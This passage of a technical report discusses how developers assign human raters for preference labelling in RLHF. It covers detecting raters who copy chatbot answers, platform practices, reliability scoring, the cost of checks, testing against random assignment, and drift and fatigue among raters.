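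About 39% of the 44 requesters had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers. The signs of AI use they relied on most were writing that seemed AI-generated and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. A worker who writes fluently and works quickly could lose pay without having used a chatbot, and then lose future jobs because of a lower approval rating.

Raters submit comparisons with a click, so the developer has no writing to examine for signs of chatbot use. Scoring raters may make this problem worse. Xu and Malkin note that chatbots can pass typical attention checks, arguably better than people can. A chatbot would presumably also do well on gold questions chosen by a reward model, and answer repeated comparisons fairly consistently. A rater who pasted everything into a chatbot could therefore look like one of the most reliable raters, and an assignment system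 would send them more work, leaving the developer to pay human rates for AI labels.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt peer prediction to raters who may be copying a chatbot's judgments. The developer has a chatbot judge at least some of the same comparisons, then measures how far raters agree beyond what the chatbot's judgments would predict. Suppose the chatbot prefers a response whose jokes would hurt a grieving reader, and Ana and Cara both reject it for that reason. Their agreement is evidence that they read it. If Ben agrees with them only when the chatbot does too, his labels give the developer no information beyond the chatbot's judgments.

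The method detected low-effort cheating on real crowdsourcing datasets, but its guarantees hold only under certain conditions. It would work best on comparisons where people often disagree with AI judges, which are also the ones worth paying humans to label. A careful rater whose taste matches the chatbot's would be at a disadvantage, so a low score seems a better reason to review a rater's work than to remove the rater.

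### How platforms allocate rating work now

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, 21 years after its launch. The only reason it gave was an assessment of its services. Most of the crowdsourcing research in this field depended on the platform. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that many workers had already moved to competitors, and names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that recruit people to train models.

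Workers on Mechanical Turk mainly chose their own jobs. But requesters could restrict jobs to workers who had passed a test, and could reject finished work, which damaged the worker's reputation. The Next Web contrasts Mechanical Turk, which paid a few cents per job, with newer firms that sell access to selected workforces and expert annotation.

On Prolific, researchers can set many of the entry requirements for their studies. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* required workers to live in the US or UK, speak English as a first language and have attended college, in addition to having the required approval rating. The researchers also tested workers on four examples on which almost all earlier annotators had agreed. Like most gold questions, these examples covered only clear cases.

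Much less is public about how companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor assign comparisons once someone has joined, which fits Lambert's description of preference data collection as opaque. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for this kind of work. The user wrote that people "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about losing their access and pay. An anonymous post is weak evidence, and the people who lost access might dispute it. Without figures from the companies, outsiders can't tell how often low scores lead to removal, how many removals are mistaken, or how long raters wait for work.

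The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2026 to introduce rules on employment status and algorithmic management, and The Next Web reports that it covers platforms for small online tasks. A system that scores raters and decides who gets work looks like a clear case of algorithmic management, so a developer with raters in the EU may need to explain its scores.

### Unpaid users as raters

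Chatbot users who compare two answers to their own questions face almost none of these incentives. They aren't paid for their choices or penalized for bad ones. If a score has no consequences for them, they have no reason to manipulate it, and most would have no reason to ask another chatbot which answer they like. They also know what they wanted from the question. But as Cai and Li point out, they have no incentive to take care either, and someone in a hurry may click whichever answer lets them move on fastest.

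Each comparison also has only one natural rater, the user who asked the question, so the company doesn't face the usual problem of assigning raters. It can decide which users see two answers and how much to trust their choices afterwards. But if it asked another user to judge the answers, it would lose the first user's knowledge of what they meant.

Cai and Li deal with the second decision by pairing a stronger model with a weaker one, as described earlier, and estimating attentiveness in two repeated steps:

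1. Given a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, the method works out how likely each user is to be attentive from how often they picked the stronger model.
2. It uses those results to improve the guess about the whole group, then returns to the first step.

The company then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. Cai and Li report that this improved the trained models in their experiments.

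The method is limited when users have short histories, since it can take around 150 choices to recognise a careful user. A company with millions of users can discard most of those it is unsure about and still have plenty of labels, but the remaining labels will come disproportionately from heavy users, whose tastes may differ from everyone else's.

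## Running the assignment and testing it against random assignment

Developers can't train on the labels they use to check raters, so an assignment system is worth using only if its benefit outweighs the loss of those labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that complex quality-control methods don't suit one-off jobs, and that few have spread to commercial platforms. A developer buying a single small batch should probably assign the comparisons at random and weight the labels afterwards.

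### The procedure

The following version assumes about 100 raters and a new batch of comparisons every week or two.

1. Run a pilot with random assignment. Give some of the comparisons to several raters, mix in gold questions, and repeat a few comparisons with the order of the answers switched.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability by subject, using broad subjects such as code or tax and shrinking each estimate towards the rater's overall average.
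3. Before anyone sees the next batch, set aside a random tenth of its comparisons. This is the random arm, which the system assigns at random for as long as the project runs.
4. Send each of the other factual comparisons to one of the most reliable available raters for its subject, with a cap on any one person's share of the subject and of the whole batch. Comparisons about taste go at random to anyone who passes the checks for care.
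5. Use about 5% of assignments to explore. These favour new raters and people whose scores are low or out of date, but everyone has some chance of getting one.
6. Log the rater, the comparison, the time and the probability with which the system made that assignment.
7. Re-estimate reliability after each batch, giving recent checks more weight, and return to step 3.

The 10% and 5% are reasonable starting points, not experimental findings.

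The logged probabilities let the developer correct for the system's choices. With 100 raters, random assignment gives each of them a 1% chance of getting any comparison. If the system gave Ana a 4% chance of getting one, her label should count a quarter as much in an estimate of what random assignment would have produced. A label from someone with a 0.2% chance should count five times as much. No weight can correct for a rater who had no chance, so exploration has to give every rater some chance of getting each comparison.

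Tran-Thanh, Stein and colleagues tested a simpler scheme in *Efficient crowdsourcing of unknown experts using bounded multi-armed bandits* (2014), using data from oDesk, a freelancing site. The scheme spent 15% of the budget trying all the candidates equally, then hired those with the best estimated quality per dollar, up to the number of hours each could work. In simulations using real prices and quality ratings, it achieved up to 95% of what was possible with perfect knowledge and beat the existing methods by up to 300%. With budgets under $100, it did about as well as simpler methods. Its performance fell as the number of candidates grew, because each got fewer trials.

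The researchers also tried dropping weak candidates during the trial phase, but this made the results worse with larger budgets. They suggest that an employer needs a good ranking of everyone because the best workers soon reach their workload limits. A developer that limits how many comparisons its best raters can do should likewise keep testing the middling ones. But unlike a developer collecting preference comparisons, these simulated employers could see how good each piece of work was.

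### What 20,000 labels buy

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 labels from 100 raters. Half the raters are always careful (η = 1), and the other half have a care rate of 0.6. One unit of information is the amount in one fully careful label on a close pair.

If the developer assigns the comparisons at random and ignores who gave which label, the average care rate is 0.8. Information grows with the square of the care rate, so each label provides 0.64 units of information and the whole batch provides 12,800.

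Now suppose the developer first uses c labels to check each rater, then gives all the remaining work to the careful half. The developer gets 20,000 − 100c units.

| Checks per rater | Labels left for training | Units of information | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18,000 | 18,000 | +41% |
| 40 | 16,000 | 16,000 | +25% |
| 72 | 12,800 | 12,800 | no gain |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | nothing left |

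A developer who already knew the care rates could also weight the randomly assigned labels, raising their value to 13,600 units. But if it needs 40 checks per rater to learn those rates, weighting alone yields only 10,880 units, less than doing no checks at all.

The table assumes that the checks sort raters perfectly. Forty good gold questions would nearly do so, because careless raters would get about 32 right and careful ones all 40. With less informative checks, some careless raters get into the chosen half. If each rater does 40 checks, the gain disappears once careless raters make up about 26% of that half. Forty repeated comparisons could result in about that share if careful raters changed their minds as often as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did.

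It also assumes that the careful raters have time for more work, since each has to provide 360 labels, including checks, instead of 200. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of AI-written work, reports a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At that rate, each careful rater would work 11.5 hours instead of 6.4. If nobody can do more than 200 labels, the careless half still has to do half of the training labels, and the total falls to 10,880 units even with ideal weighting.

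**The gain depends heavily on how much raters differ.** With care rates of 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 1 and 0.6, random assignment is still worth 12,800 units, but choosing the better half after 40 checks is worth 12,960, a gain of about 1%. Telling the two groups apart would also take more checks. The developer should look at the spread of scores in the pilot before building anything.

Checks may also cost more than ordinary labels. If an expert judges 40 of each rater's comparisons and charges five times as much per label, the expert's fees alone use up the whole budget. But the example understates the gain on clear-cut comparisons. Where 95% of careful raters prefer the same answer, the version with 40 checks would produce about three times as much information as random assignment, though a developer has less reason to buy labels for such comparisons.

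The gain over random assignment grows when the same raters work on several batches, because they need the full set of checks only once. Suppose the same 100 raters return for four more batches of 20,000 labels, and five checks each per batch are enough to keep their scores current. Over the five batches, the developer gets 94,000 units, compared with 64,000 from random assignment, so the gain rises from 25% to 47%. Keeping a random arm of 2,000 labels reduces each batch's total by about 720 units, or a little under 4%. If half of the raters left after each batch, though, the developer would have to give 50 new raters the full 40 checks every time.

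### Few raters or many

Concentrating the work on 50 people has a cost that this calculation leaves out. Labels from the same person share that person's tastes, so they contain less information about what people in general like than the same number of labels from different people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. Dividing the number of labels by D gives the equivalent number of independent labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the formula to groups of raters who share working conditions. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 is worth only about 48 independent raters.

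Some questions of taste affect many comparisons, such as whether people like long answers. If ρ is 0.01 for such a question, random assignment, with 200 labels from each of 100 people, gives the equivalent of about 6,700 independent labels, or 5,400 after allowing for the careless half. The 16,000 labels from 50 careful people are equivalent to about 3,800. The scheme therefore gains 25% on individual comparisons but loses about 30% when used to estimate the average taste for length. At ρ = 0.001, the two methods perform about equally on that estimate. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for preference raters, but a developer could estimate it from the pilot.

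An experiment on pool size seems at first to favour small pools. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people, keeping the total number of labelled pairs the same. The raters were real people recruited online, who compared movements of simulated robots. The researchers added artificial errors only in a separate test. They then used each reward model to train a robot and measured how well it moved.

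With an ordinary reward model, the robots did much worse as the pool of raters grew, but pool size hardly mattered with a model that combines four specialised parts differently for each movement. The two models were about equal with 10 raters, but with 100 the specialised one scored 84.3 and the ordinary one 77.4.

Ten people disagree less than a hundred do, so it's easier to fit one reward model to their labels. That helped here because a robot has an agreed goal, such as running without falling over. A reward model for a chatbot could fit ten people's labels just as well but learn their particular tastes. For language models, the result supports using reward models that can handle disagreement more than it supports using fewer raters.

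### Comparing the two arms

The clearest test is to train one reward model on labels from the random arm and another on assigned labels, then see which better predicts what people prefer. Both should start from the same model and cost the same in total. If checks take up a fifth of the assignment budget, the comparison should be between 2,000 random labels and 1,600 assigned ones. The total for the assigned labels should also include engineering and any extra pay for the best raters. A 10% random arm is enough for monitoring, but a developer who is still deciding whether to adopt the system would do better to split the first few batches evenly between random and assigned raters.

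The test labels should come from new recruits or from raters drawn at random from the whole pool, and neither arm should train on those labels. If the system favours raters who like short answers and those same raters judge the test, the assigned arm will win because it was trained to their taste, and the test won't show that other users like its answers less. Factual questions about drug interactions need a separate test with answers confirmed by outside experts, since a random sample of people can't judge them.

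Detecting a small improvement takes many test labels. Suppose the two reward models choose different answers in 15% of test comparisons, and one of them is right 2 percentage points more often. The developer needs about 2,900 accurate test labels to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

People's choices are noisier than that. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if each choice had a 20% chance of going against the rater's usual preference. With test labels this noisy, even a perfect reward model would score 80%. The 2-point difference would shrink to 1.2 points, and the developer would need about 8,200 test labels. That is two fifths of the budget in the example, so building up the test set over several batches makes sense.

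The developer should also check whether the result depends on a few people. In *JudgmentBench*, people preferred the higher-quality of two outputs 66.9% of the time. The researchers left out each person in turn, and the figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. Ghafouri and colleagues did a similar check on the inconsistencies they found in PRISM. They compared a plain average over all cases with one that gave each person equal weight, so that prolific raters couldn't dominate. The two averages differed by less than one point in every category. A developer could report test accuracy both ways and investigate if the two figures differ.

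A better reward model is only an intermediate result. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested its chat characters directly on users. In week-long trials on randomly sampled groups of users, seven of eight new models increased engagement. A developer with enough users could run such a trial with one model from each arm. Engagement isn't the same as quality, though, so it would be better to also ask users which answers they preferred.

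### Cases where random selection won

Random assignment is a strong baseline, so assignment by estimated reliability should be properly tested against it. In the closest recent evidence, some methods with good theoretical arguments behind them have done worse than random choice. That evidence relies on AI judges and concerns systems that choose comparisons rather than raters.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with DPO, generating new answers as training went on. They compared choosing answer pairs at random with an active method that first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated quality. Active selection did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and it made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest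 that new answers from the current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

They also ran standard tests of general ability. When a weak reward model acted as the judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons but lost over 10 percentage points on these tests. A developer comparing two arms could easily miss such a loss if they looked only at preferences.

Active selection did help with Gemma-2B, one of the weakest models, where some runs with random pairs collapsed. In one setting, general ability changed by an average of −9.6 points with random pairs (standard deviation 15.9), while active selection kept the average change close to zero. A difference between arms can therefore come from one unlucky training run, so the developer should repeat each run several times. The experiment covered only one active method and only models with up to 7 billion parameters,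 so other methods might do better.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* had more mixed results. It compared several ways of picking two answers to each prompt and measured how much the resulting data improved a model on four benchmarks. Random pairs raised the average score by 0.046. Three established methods raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023, and two of them produced worse reward models than random pairs. But two new methods, which look for pairs with a large gap in quality, raised the average by 0.120 and 0.127 and produced better reward models. All of these differences are larger than the measured noise.

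The two methods that lost on both measures were good at finding strong answers, but they often paired one strong answer with another, and the model learned little from those pairs. This is a problem for the information formula, which favours close pairs. A rule can be optimal for the quantity it maximises and still choose poor training data. The same could happen with rules for choosing raters, and on PRISM the evidence that choosing rater groups helped was already weak. Simulating the assignment rule therefore can't replace training models on the data from both arms.

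### Why higher agreement isn't enough

A rise in agreement among raters does not by itself show that the system works, because agreement can rise when the chosen raters are more careful or when they are more alike. Developers will be tempted to judge the system by agreement anyway, since it is easy to measure and will probably rise.

Raters may also share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. In *JudgmentBench*, length was associated with about 66% of people's above-chance preference for the higher-quality outputs. Better answers may need to be longer, so this doesn't show that people chose them for their length.

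The timing of labelling can also affect agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the students scored 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart.

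The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but three people who reach the same tweet in the same minute may well be sitting together or have just come from the same discussion of the guidelines. Later batches also took longer and had lower agreement, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of tiredness. An assignment system that sends a comparison to three raters who happen to be online at the same time could raise agreement without improving their judgments.

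### When the system starts to go wrong

The most likely problem is that a few raters do most of the work. This can happen even without reliability scores. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. The developer can track concentration by squaring each rater's share of the labels, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is 100 if 100 raters do equal amounts, but only 31 if 20 of them share 80% of the work. If the result falls too far, the developer should tighten the caps. If that leaves a subject with too few good raters, the developer needs to recruit more.

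Low scores that never recover are easy to miss because nothing seems to change. The developer should look for raters whose estimates have stayed the same for weeks because they have had no new checks. Exploration should include these raters. Setting aside 5% of 20,000 labels gives 1,000, enough for 20 comparisons each if half of the 100 raters are getting no other work.

Scores can also be out of date for people who are working all the time. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, studied crowdworkers judging whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some got worse over time and others improved. A worker who gets five questions wrong and then five right has the same average as one who does the reverse, but is probably a better choice for the next question. Their model gives each worker a hidden level of performance that changes from one label to the next:

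$$x_t = c+\varphi x_{t-1}+\text{noise}$$

The chance that label t is correct rises with x_t along a logistic curve. The closer φ is to 1, the longer a worker's good or bad spell tends to last. Jung and colleagues found that, for all but seven workers, the model predicted whether the next label would be correct better than a running average did.

It needs to know whether each earlier label was correct, which a preference developer learns only for its checks. A simpler option is to multiply the weight of all old checks by 0.8 every week. With five new checks a week, the total weight of a rater's record never exceeds that of 25 new checks, so the reliability estimate responds quickly to change but stays fairly noisy.

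Fatigue affects the pattern of raters' labels as well as their scores. In the Setswana study, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three students also repeated the same label several times in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. Labelling speed did not help predict disagreement. When answers appear in random order, a rater choosing on quality should switch between left and right about half the time, so runs of clicks on the same side should average two. Longer runs are a reason to shorten sessions and add a few checks. The end of the university term may have contributed to the fall in agreement, and raters with other jobs will have busy periods too.

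Assignment by subject could increase the strain of distressing work. If Ana is good at judging answers to people in crisis, the system may send her those conversations all day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that distressing work might lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of labels came from raters in that state, and each was 15 percentage points more likely to favour such an answer, the overall preference for these answers would rise by 3 points, and buying more labels wouldn't reduce the shift. Agreement checks might not detect it, because the judgments of everyone doing the same work could shift in the same direction. This effect is still a hypothesis, and most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation. But a cap on distressing comparisons per session makes sense for the raters' sake alone.

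Delays are easier to spot. A question about Portuguese inheritance law may wait days for the one rater who knows the subject, by which time the model that wrote the answers may have changed. Each comparison should have a deadline, after which the system sends it to the next-best rater and records the change. If comparisons on a subject keep missing their deadlines, the developer has to find more raters who know it, since better reliability estimates won't help.

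The comparisons also change as the models improve. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on an earlier model's answers becomes less accurate as the new model's answers move away from them. Even unlimited labels on the old answers may then not lead to the best model. The usual remedy is to collect labels in rounds, using answers from the latest model each time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that shorter rounds improve the results more but require training new models more often.

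Reliability scores go out of date for the same reason. A rater who was good at spotting made-up facts in an old model's answers may be no better than average when both answers are accurate and differ in how clearly they explain a tax rule. In every round, the developer should replace some of the gold questions with ones based on new answers. The random arm helps explain any drop in scores on these new questions. If scores fall in both arms, the comparisons have probably become harder. If they fall only among the raters the system favours, those raters may be tired or overloaded, and the developer should give some of their work to others.
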